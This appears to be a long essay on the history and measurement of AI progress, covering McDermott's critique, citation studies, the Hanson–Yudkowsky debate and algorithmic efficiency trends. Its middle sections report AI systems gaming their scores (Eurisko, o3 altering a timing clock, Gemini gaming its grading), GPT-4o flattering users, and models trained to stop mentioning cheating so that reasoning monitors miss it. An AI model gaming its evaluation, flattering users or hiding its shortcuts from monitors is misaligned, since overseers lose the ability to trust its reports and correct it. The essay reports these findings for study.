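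A student who reads this thesis a few years later will think somebody has solved the problem. If she proposes to build version II, her supervisor may tell her it's old work. She can't extend it, because there is no program, and she can't find out where version I broke down, because the thesis describes the remedies but not the details of the failure. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a post for programmers about the article, Paine (2009) thought researchers were still doing this 33 years later, and not only in AI.

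McDermott wanted universities to accept thorough reports on version I of a program, along with a copy that other people could run. Users could then see how far they could move from the published examples before the program failed. He wrote that the field was "starving for a few carefully documented failures". He also said that he had made the mistakes he described, and that other fields probably had faults just as bad.

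Lenat's program AM, written before Eurisko and Cyc, started from simple ideas about sets and arrived at prime numbers and other mathematical concepts. In 1984 two British computer scientists, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, compared his general description of AM with the details in his thesis. They found that the program was less uniform than he had suggested, and that its listed rules did not fully explain some of its best discoveries. Lenat and a colleague, John Seely Brown, replied the same year with an unusually frank explanation of why AM had seemed to work. AM made small changes to short LISP programs, and such changes often happen to produce another meaningful concept in elementary mathematics but produce nonsense in most other subjects.

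Researchers have since come closer to what McDermott wanted. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS began encouraging authors to submit code in 2019, about three quarters of the accepted papers included it, up from about half the year before. But the makers of the largest commercial models publish neither the code nor the full design.

### Names that assume success

The same article introduced the term "wishful mnemonic" for a name that describes what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. If a researcher calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, both readers and the researcher may believe that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out part of understanding. He thought the General Problem Solver's name had caused needless excitement, and proposed "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" as a more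 honest name.

As Mitchell points out, researchers now also name benchmarks after the abilities they hope to measure. One from 2015 tests "natural language inference". The program reads a sentence describing a picture, then a second sentence, and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple program that was given only the second sentence. The task can't be done by inference without the first sentence, and guessing would get about a third of the answers right, but the program got 67%. The people paid to write the contradictions had often used words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", and the program had learned to associate these words with contradictions.

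In this case, researchers responded to a published failure. Testing a program on half of each question became a common check for new benchmarks of this kind, and some benchmark designers began removing questions that a program could answer from that half alone.

### Publishing what did not work

Researchers could always publish proofs that a method could not do something, such as Minsky and Papert's results on perceptrons, because a proof is an achievement in its own right. It was much harder to publish a finding that a promising method ran properly but performed worse than a simpler one.

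In explanation-based learning, a symbolic method of the 1980s, a program studied one solved problem, worked out why the solution was correct, and stored a general rule for later use. It then had to check every stored rule on every new problem. If a rule takes 0.2 seconds to check and saves ten seconds on one problem in a hundred, then over a hundred problems the checks take twenty seconds and the rule saves only ten, so the program would be faster without the rule. Steven Minton, who worked on the method at Carnegie Mellon, knew for some time that learning could slow his programs down. He published this only when he also had a remedy, which was to estimate whether each rule was worth keeping. The developers of Soar, a program that also stored rules, met a similar problem and published an analysis of it in 1990.

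In 1989 one of the main machine learning journals invited short notes on instructive failures and on experiments that nobody could repeat. The invitation seems to have had little lasting effect, since researchers were still creating special outlets for such work in 2020. Two series of workshops on negative results began that year, one of them called *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*.

When failures go unpublished, a field can appear to advance when it isn't advancing. In 2019 Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and two colleagues in Italy and Austria examined 18 neural network methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. With reasonable effort they could reproduce only seven. Six of the seven often performed worse than much simpler methods, some of them decades old, when the simple methods were properly tuned. Recommendation is a small part of AI, so these figures don't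 apply to the whole field. But each of those papers had reported an improvement, and a later team that used one as its starting point would have had little real progress to build on.

### What citation counts can show

Several researchers have tried to measure neglect of earlier work by the age of the papers cited. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) examined about 71,500 papers on language processing published up to 2021. About 62% of the works cited were published in the five years before the paper citing them, and about 17% were more than ten years old. The share of references to work at least ten years old rose to about 30% by 2014, then fell to about 17.5% by 2021.

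Older works made up a smaller share of references in 2021 than in 2014, but the number of references per paper rose by 42%. A typical paper with 20 references in 2014 would have cited six older works (30% of 20), while a 2021 paper with 28 references would have cited five. On this rough calculation, authors cited nearly as much old work as before and added many references to recent work.

*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) compared natural language processing with other fields, using about 300,000 papers from 15 fields posted to a preprint server between 2013 and 2022. The average age of cited works fell steeply in all four AI fields and rose in several of the others.

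| Field | Average age of cited work in 2013, years | In 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.61 | 7.24 |
| Language processing | 10.90 | 6.15 |
| Machine learning | 10.91 | 7.61 |
| Computer vision | 9.54 | 5.93 |
| Algorithms and data structures | 12.95 | 14.23 |
| Particle physics (theory tested by experiment) | 10.34 | 13.66 |
| Differential equations | 14.93 | 17.17 |

They attribute the fall to the pace of these fields, which produce so much new work that older work goes out of date quickly. Growth alone can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose that authors choose references completely at random from everything published before, and that each year's output is *g* times the previous year's. If last year's papers count as one year old, the average age of a reference is then

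g / (g − 1)

With growth of 10% a year, this is 1.1 / 0.1 = 11 years. With growth of 50% it is three years, even though nobody in this imaginary field prefers new work. Nguyen and Eger report that submissions to the main language processing conference rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, or about 20% a year. The formula then gives six years, close to the 6.15 they measured. The match is partly luck, because the field had not always grown at that rate and its researchers also cite work from other fields. Still, growth can produce a number like theirs without any neglect of older work.

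In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) reject this explanation. They sampled papers from a database of about 240 million, covering 20 fields from 1980 to 2023, and found that many fields outside AI had also begun to cite old work less, mostly between 2015 and 2020. Language processing had the sharpest decline, 12.8% from its peak, or 10.4% after adjusting for the growing number of papers.

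Their adjustment is hard to accept. They divide the average age by the logarithm of the number of papers, which rises as a field grows, so the adjustment makes a decline look larger when a correction for growth should make it look smaller. If a field went from 100 papers a year to 1,000 while the average age fell from ten years to eight, the real decline would be 20% but the adjusted decline about 47%. Their finding about other fields is stronger evidence against Nguyen and Eger, because several of those fields were growing much more slowly than AI. Even so, the two studies disagree about mathematics, where the average age rose in one database and the share of older references has fallen since 2017 in the other. The details depend a good deal on which papers a database contains.

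None of these studies measures forgetting directly. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this would require experts to judge which of the uncited works were good and relevant. A reference list also doesn't show whether a work is missing because researchers didn't know about it or because its idea is so widely known that people no longer cite its source. Hardly anyone who measures a language model in bits cites Shannon, and programmers use backpropagation every day through software that does the calculus for them. But Rumelhart's team did not cite Werbos in 1986 because they had not heard of him.

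An idea can also look forgotten years before it is widely used. Wahle and colleagues mention the LSTM, a network with a built-in memory for reading sequences. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997, but it came into wide use only when computers were fast enough, well over a decade later. Someone counting citations in 2005 might have listed it among the ideas the field had forgotten.

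### Satisfying the score

A more direct test is to take a mistake that somebody described long ago and see whether people still make it. One of the best-known examples comes from Eurisko, a program Lenat developed around 1980. Eurisko used rules of thumb to make discoveries and to invent new rules. Each rule had a worth of up to 1,000, which rose when the rule contributed to something valuable, and the program relied more on rules with a high worth. One newly invented rule soon reached 999, and Lenat's team could not at first see why. They eventually found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

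The rule had scored well without doing what the score was meant to reward. The team found this hard to prevent, because Eurisko's rules could change any part of the program, including the safeguards. They finally moved a small part of the code to where the rules could not change it. Lenat and Brown described all this in print.

Later researchers knew about such cases. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, which earned more points than finishing the race. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public list of similar behaviour, which includes Eurisko's rule. Researchers also applied the lesson when designing systems. DeepSeek's team wrote that they scored R1-Zero's mathematics with fixed checks because a learned reward model was too easy to exploit in large-scale training.

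The behaviour continued anyway. In June 2025 METR, an organisation in California that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one, it was supposed to make a program run faster but instead altered the clock that timed it. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the user had wanted this, and it answered no each time. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that its model also tried to game its grading during training in rare cases.

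Part of this plainly repeats the mistake made with Eurisko. The people who set the timing task left the clock where the model could change it, although Lenat had published the remedy four decades earlier. But the general problem has no remedy, because nobody can write a score that captures everything a person wants from a long piece of work. Even an engineer who knows the whole history of such failures may have to use an imperfect score, and it would be unfair to call that ignoring a lesson.

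The same is true of approval from users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with almost anything. The company said it had given too much weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Reading understanding into fluent text

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a warning about convincing programs before he wrote ELIZA, the most famous one. His 1962 article, *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent*, discusses a program that played gomoku, or five in a row. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) observes that he had little interest in the program's method, which he called simple. He was struck by how well the program kept up a "wonderful illusion of spontaneity", and remarked that people who finally learned how it worked often felt a little fooled.

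In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for a keyword in what the person had typed and applied a rule attached to it. One such rule could put whatever followed "I am" after "How long have you been", so someone who typed "I am unhappy" would be asked how long they had been unhappy. The rule would work the same way on a made-up word such as "flurbish". Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

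People now call this tendency to read understanding into fluent text the ELIZA effect, and knowing about it offers limited protection. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, concluded that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, based on his conversations with it. Google disagreed and later fired him.

A 2025 experiment suggests that a short conversation reveals little about a program's abilities. Cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked participants to chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Participants chose ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o, given brief instructions, 21%. They chose GPT-4.5, told to play a particular kind of young person, 73% of the time. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, although only GPT-4o could write software or summarise a legal contract. The test mainly measured how human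 each program seemed, which depends on tone and typing habits as much as on ability.

Researchers have partly heeded Weizenbaum's warning. They seldom treat a pleasant conversation as evidence of intelligence, and some have designed tests meant to be harder to fake, such as Levesque's questions about trophies and suitcases. Companies have less reason to heed it, because customers like assistants that sound warm and attentive. The warning can also be taken too far, since ELIZA shows only that conversation is weak evidence of understanding. We can't use it to judge a model that also finds the error in a program or proves a theorem.

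### A known mistake made by accident

Models that reason at length usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so another program can check it for signs of cheating. A model that is going to alter the clock often writes that plan down. Developers may be tempted to penalise the model whenever such a plan appears.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this and reported the result in March 2025. At first the model cheated less. With further training it cheated again but stopped mentioning it in its written reasoning, where the monitor could have caught it. That July, more than forty researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, said in a joint paper that written reasoning was a useful source of information for safety and warned that training could easily destroy it.

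Suppose that a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 20 of every 100 tasks and mentions it in its reasoning each time. Training then penalises each mention. The model can avoid the penalty by solving the task properly or by not mentioning the shortcut, and training rewards both equally. If it still takes 20 shortcuts afterwards but mentions only 8, shortcuts will seem to have fallen by 60% to anyone who reads the reasoning.

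Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The model discussed shortcuts openly much less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Google made this mistake even though the failure had already been documented, its own researchers had helped to publicise it, and the company had a rule against repeating it. The mistake happened because a training run for a large model has many interacting parts, and one of them did something its builders had not intended. Knowing the earlier research better would not have prevented that, though an automatic check that no penalty reaches the model's reasoning might have. By publishing the error, Google gave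 other companies a reason to build such a check and supplied evidence from a large commercial training run, which outsiders can't easily produce.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now do some of the research themselves. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results against the standard it expects of employees. It reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that no model met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt, and have trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

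These models rarely lack knowledge of earlier work, since their training included much of the published literature. Their weakness is closer to the one McDermott described, in which a researcher saw the faults in version I and wrote as if he had fixed them. But a model that relies on its first attempt may hand over version I without looking for faults. Epoch's tasks came from a single organisation, and models working in large teams, where some check the others' work, may do better.

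AI research agents could make failures much easier to record. A person who spends three months on a method that doesn't work has little to gain by writing it up, but an agent's software can save every unsuccessful run automatically, at almost no cost. Another agent can then search thousands of these records before starting a new experiment. The records will help only if they show which runs failed, and a model that rates its own output above better work will sometimes label a failure as a success.

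## How large the advances have been

Records of individual experiments would also help settle how much each advance contributes. Hanson calls progress lumpy if a few large advances account for most of it. If AI progress is lumpy, one team could suddenly pull far ahead of its rivals with a single large advance. Rivals should stay fairly close together if progress consists mainly of small improvements.

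### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky began arguing about this in 2008, on a blog they both wrote for, and debated it in person in 2011. Yudkowsky thought about ten insights, and possibly only one or two, separated existing AI from human-level intelligence. He expected better algorithms to matter much more than faster hardware, and guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of the time.

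Hanson replied that most useful tools need thousands of small insights, which a large community of builders and users accumulates over time. He pointed to research on innovation in other fields, where most of the value usually comes from small improvements. He accepted that some insights are large but thought these were rare. The two men disagreed about how much of the total value comes from the largest advances, and a list of famous breakthroughs can't settle that.

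In October 2017 Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as strong evidence for his side, because within days it had surpassed its predecessors without using centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson answered that one big gain in AI should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often such gains happen, just as one big earthquake should hardly change estimates of how often big earthquakes happen. He said two in a row would be stronger evidence.

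Invented numbers can show how far this reply works. Suppose that a very large advance has a 20% chance of happening in any year if Yudkowsky is right, and a 5% chance if Hanson is right. One such advance then favours Yudkowsky by four to one, which is more than Hanson's analogy suggests. But each year without one favours Hanson by 95 to 80, so about eight such years cancel out one large advance. Anyone who counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for Yudkowsky must therefore also count the years without a large advance as evidence for Hanson. It's also doubtful that AlphaGo Zero was a single large advance, since in DeepMind's own tests much of its strength came from two separate changes to the network's design.

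### A test using citations

In March 2018 Hanson proposed a test based on citations rather than a single example. He reasoned that large advances should attract more citations than small ones, so if a few large advances make up an unusual share of a field's progress, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. He had read in the journal *Science* that citations are about equally concentrated in most fields, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. He expected recent machine learning to be similar, but gave no separate figures for it.

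Filippo Radicchi and two colleagues had found in 2008 that a single curve, a lognormal with a variance of about 1.3, fitted many fields. "Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the citation count follows the ordinary bell curve. The share of citations that goes to the top 1% of papers then follows in four steps:

1. The standard deviation of the logarithm is the square root of 1.3, or 1.14.
2. On a bell curve, the top 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations above the middle.
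3. Counting citations instead of papers gives highly cited papers more weight. With a lognormal, this moves the whole bell curve up by 1.14 standard deviations.
4. The cut-off is now only 2.33 − 1.14 = 1.19 standard deviations above the middle, and about 12% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

The top 1% of papers therefore receive about 12% of the citations. If machine learning were much lumpier, with a variance of 3, the top 1% would receive about 28%, and the difference would be easy to see in the data.

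However, citations may not measure the size of an advance. Hanson noted that authors might cite papers according to their rank within a field. Suppose the three best results in one field are worth 3, 2 and 1, and those in another are worth 100, 10 and 1. If authors in both fields cite the best result most and the next best less, in the same proportions, the fields will have the same citation curve, although progress in the second is far lumpier. Hanson thought this unlikely. But papers also gain citations because they already have many, which makes counts unequal even when the papers are equally good.

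One reader raised a different problem, using the atomic bomb as an example. Many small improvements each added nothing to the bomb's explosive power, because there was no working device yet, but together they took it from zero to about 22 kilotons. A series of small steps in the work therefore counts as one enormous step if we measure the result.

### Whose predictions held up

In 2023 an independent reviewer went through some 700 pages of the debate, looking for predictions that the following fifteen years had tested.

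| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising project? | no | yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which would come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Could AI systems easily share knowledge and improvements? | no | yes | Hanson |
| Did algorithms matter far more than computing power? | yes | no | Hanson |
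| Would AI need the knowledge people had accumulated? | mostly not | yes | unclear |
| Would progress come from a few insights or many? | a few | many | Hanson, on one reading |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and that one could argue for anything from a tie to a clear win. The main evidence on the last question was a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways.

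Several readers objected. One thought that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in computing power, with at most two new insights, and that later teams would match it with much simpler programs. Because GPT-4's design is secret, outsiders can't check who was right. Another reader disputed the verdict on sharing, arguing that developers mostly train each new system from scratch. That is true of many large models, but their developers do share methods. The transformer spread from translation to nearly every branch of AI within a few years, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

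Readers also disagreed about computing power. One thought that researchers in 2008 might have invented the transformer if someone had sent them modern chips. He also thought that if they had been sent the papers instead, they would have got a long way on the hardware they had. Both guesses are plausible because better algorithms and faster computers make each other more useful, so it's hard to give either a fixed share of the credit.

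The reviewer was surprised to find so few clear predictions in such a long debate. If people still argue about whether a prediction came true after the evidence is in, it was probably too vague to be very useful.

### What counts as a discontinuity

AI Impacts, a research group founded by Katja Grace, studied the subject by looking at other technologies. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its earlier trend. The group measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if the best chess rating had been rising by 50 points a year, a program that added 250 would represent five years of progress. In the actual ratings, AI Impacts found a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007.

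By the same method, AlexNet represented about four years of progress in one year. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, then by 9.4 points in 2012, when AlexNet won. That advance was large enough to change the field but well short of the ten years that AI Impacts uses as its threshold for a large discontinuity. The estimate is rough because the earlier trend is based on only two contests.

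Sudden jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate seem to be rare. AI Impacts initially verified about five. In 2020, after the group had examined nearly forty trends, Grace reported that ten events had each put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. They included the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987, but nothing in AI. With nuclear weapons, the energy released per kilogram of explosive jumped by thousands of years' worth of progress, but there was no clear jump in the energy released per dollar.

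Another forecaster read short histories of 50 technologies and judged that 24% had a big discontinuity at some point, a much higher rate. Critics doubted several of his examples. One was a new type of transistor, but the price of computation fell at about the same rate before and after its invention. His figure also covers the whole life of a technology, while the dispute about AGI concerns one moment. If a technology develops over fifty years and has a 24% chance of one big jump at a random time, the chance of a jump in a given five-year period is 2.4%. But jumps may not come at random times, and some people think one is especially likely when AGI arrives.

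Progress can also be smooth and still take people by surprise. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about a later round of the debate, describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from 5 to 15, but the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. Plotting the right measure afterwards would show the same rate of growth in both years. Paul Christiano, who had led the work on learning from human preferences, took Hanson's side in this debate. He made the testable prediction that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

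### Would AGI bring a jump?

AI Impacts also reviewed reasons why AGI might be an exception. One is that humans are vastly more successful than chimpanzees although the two species separated fairly recently, so a small improvement to an AI system might also have an enormous effect. The group replied that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so these abilities could appear suddenly, whereas AI developers work directly on the abilities they want. Christiano gave the same answer to Yudkowsky, who conceded that AI's path should therefore look at least somewhat different from evolution's.

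Others suspect that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, and that whoever finds it will make most of the remaining progress at once. AI Impacts answered that few of the many simple things people have invented caused large jumps. If researchers already have the algorithm and lack only computing power, as some believe, progress should be gradual unless the computing power arrives suddenly.

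A company that builds one AGI can quickly run thousands of copies, which would make an existing jump larger but wouldn't cause one. Any software can be copied this way. A new audio player spreads quickly to millions of computers and changes little, because most of them already had one that was slightly worse. Anyone who expects copying to lead to a jump therefore needs some other reason to think that the first AGI will be much better than the system before it.

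If AI systems improve AI systems, each advance could speed up the next. This argument looks stronger now than when AI Impacts wrote, because AI now does a good part of the research at the leading companies. AI Impacts observed that such feedback loops are common and rarely run away, and asked for quantitative evidence that this one would. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that progress might speed up further as AI takes on more research into algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). That would make progress faster but wouldn't necessarily cause a sudden jump.

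AI Impacts found none of these arguments convincing but called the question open. Its low estimate relies mainly on the history of other technologies and would be wrong if AGI differs from them in some way nobody has measured.

### The fall in computation needed

Studies of algorithmic progress measure advances more directly, by calculating how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. If an old method needs 100 units and a new one needs 50, the gain is twofold.

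In 2013 Grace looked at several areas of computing, including chess, Go and satisfiability solvers. As Hernandez and Brown report in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), she found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly in small increments that formed a fairly smooth curve. Grace warned that her figures were probably optimistic, since people are more likely to measure areas that are doing well. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

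To find out how many advances were responsible for these totals, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the components of a modern transformer one at a time with older versions, retrained the model, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than half. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the change to the transformer itself, gave a 21.7-fold saving, but the complete set of changes achieved only a 7.9-fold saving.

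They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an earlier type of network with a built-in memory, at different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. At the small scale of their experiments, the transformer needed roughly an eighth to a thirtieth of the LSTM's computation. They estimate an advantage of 77 times at the scale of 2017 and several hundred times at that of 2023.

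A second change also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, including Kaplan and McCandlish, who later co-founded Anthropic, had advised developers with ten times more computing power to make their models 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times more text. DeepMind found in 2022 that it was better to increase both by the same factor, about 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues put the two changes together with everything else they could measure or estimate:

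| Change | Reduction in computation, at 2023 scale | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are logarithmic because gains multiply. Two successive tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain, so each counts for half. On this measure, two changes account for 88% of eleven years of progress, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Hanson's.

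The figures for 2023 are uncertain because they depend on extending a curve far beyond the data from these experiments, whose largest model had 29 million weights. The two changes still made up most of the total when the researchers varied the key difference between the curves by 25% in either direction. But they did not test the effect of better training data, which other researchers think has mattered a great deal, and their analysis stops at 2023, before reasoning models. Ho's total is also 6.5 times larger. If many small improvements account for that difference, the two largest changes produced about 72% of the gain instead of 88%.

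The size of an advance also depends on what counts as one change. The transformer kept attention from earlier networks, along with several other existing techniques. A historian could divide the step from LSTM to transformer into smaller ones, and the advances in the table would look less uneven.

The result is another reason to doubt Hanson's citation test. The papers that introduced the transformer and Adam, a popular method for adjusting a network's weights, each had well over 100,000 citations by 2025. Yet Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of method for adjusting weights made less than a twofold difference, while the transformer made a difference of hundreds of times. Adam's paper is widely cited because nearly everyone uses the method, and they would use it even if it helped only a little.

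### Why a smooth trend cannot settle it

Because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, one old idea can look like steady algorithmic progress. Suppose a new method saves twice as much computation each time a company increases its computing power tenfold. If the company's computing power grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, as it has for notable models, the measured saving could grow by about 53% a year for a decade, even if the company developed no other new methods.

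The choice of comparison matters for the same reason. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger transformers that use only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers of the same size.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains how the usual calculation conceals this. Economists write

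C = A × T

where C is capability, T is the computation used in training, and A is the quality of the algorithms. Nobody observes A directly, so they infer it from whatever improvement T leaves unexplained. The formula assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If they help only when there is enough computation to use them, the calculation credits algorithms with gains that also depended on larger computers.

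Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thinks the error is probably small in companies' own figures. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical company that trains one model with 10^25 operations and, a year later, another with three times as many. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. If it had tested the new algorithms at the old scale, it might have found a gain of 2.5 times. Comparisons with last year's methods leave less room for error than comparisons with an LSTM, but companies rarely publish the data needed to check.

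More recent estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and a different group of colleagues compared models by their results on many benchmarks and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year. This isn't directly comparable with the figures for language models up to 2023, which were based only on how well a model predicts text.

A sixfold gain in a year could come from one large advance or from twenty small ones of 9.4% each, since 1.094^20 is about 6. Comparing only the models at the start and end of the year gives the same result in both cases. If every year brings a sixfold gain, those points form a straight line on a logarithmic scale either way. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to remove the changes one by one, as Gundlach's team did, or see the company's records.

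Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief scientist, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the most capable at the time, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had typically overestimated these figures. This weakens the 2023 verdict that Yudkowsky had overrated algorithms. It doesn't show that his guess about desktop computers was right, since 10^26 operations is still 200 million times what it took to train AlexNet, and Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He doesn't say how many changes produced the gains, so both sides of the argument about lumpiness can accept his account.

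### Two trends up to late 2026

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its method, which comes from Ho's 2025 paper, treats benchmarks like exam questions of different difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If s(C − D) is 2, it should score 88%. Two models can therefore have comparable ratings even if they never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests together.

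The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is a little over four months of progress at that rate, and the two models were released about two months apart, so Fable 5.2 was perhaps two months ahead of the trend. That is far less than the ten years AI Impacts uses as its standard for a large discontinuity. Within days, Epoch found that another OpenAI model had roughly caught up. Anthropic has also tested an unreleased model from November that scored markedly higher than Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

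However, a pseudonymous blogger points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the slope of the trend roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length. If the slope was about 7 points a year before then, two years at 14 points a year would put the best model two years ahead of the old trend without any single jump. A search for sudden jumps could easily miss such an advance.

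nostalgebraist then separates the companies. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Some people attribute the later change to AI systems that help write code. The blogger suspects that Anthropic had simply adopted large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI. If so, both men in the 2008 debate were partly right. One new way of training had a large effect, as Yudkowsky would expect, but it did not stay with one company for long.

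In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR researchers first time skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. They then give the tasks to an AI agent and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

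METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew roughly 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, calculates that the horizon had begun to grow about tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months. The essay forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training in reasoning takes up a large share of companies' computing power and can no longer expand so quickly. As with Epoch's index, the slope steepened around the time reasoning models arrived.

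By May 2026, though, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because too few tasks were long enough. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. If one model can handle 20-hour tasks, METR's 2026 test suite can't reliably show whether the next model can handle 30-hour tasks or 200-hour ones.

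## Why early progress was hard to recognise

By 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. For decades before that, AGI systems did so little that researchers could not agree which ones were promising. Goertzel (2008), in *AGI Intelligence Testing*, thought it fairly easy to tell when someone had built a human-level AGI, but called judging incremental progress "a much subtler matter". Most people would be convinced by a robot that earned a university degree on the same terms as other students, but there was no such agreement about what a machine should be able to do halfway to that point.

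### An argument from missing parts

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, suggested that the difficulty might come from general intelligence itself. They supposed, for illustration, that a human-level system needs ten parts working together, such as several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. A system with all ten would be as capable as a person, one with eight would be badly impaired, and one with six or seven could hardly do anything.

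The argument's second assumption is that for any given task, some narrow program is simpler than six of these parts and does the task better than the six together. Goertzel and Wigmore thought this plausible because they had found, with their own system OpenCog, that a part that has to exchange problems with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone. If both assumptions are true, some narrow program will beat a partly finished mind on any given test. They concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about producing impressive results along the way.

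A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could hide steady progress. Suppose a system's ability is the product of its ten parts' scores, and each score rises by ten percentage points a year.

| Year | Each part | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 80% | 11% |
| 4 | 90% | 35% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

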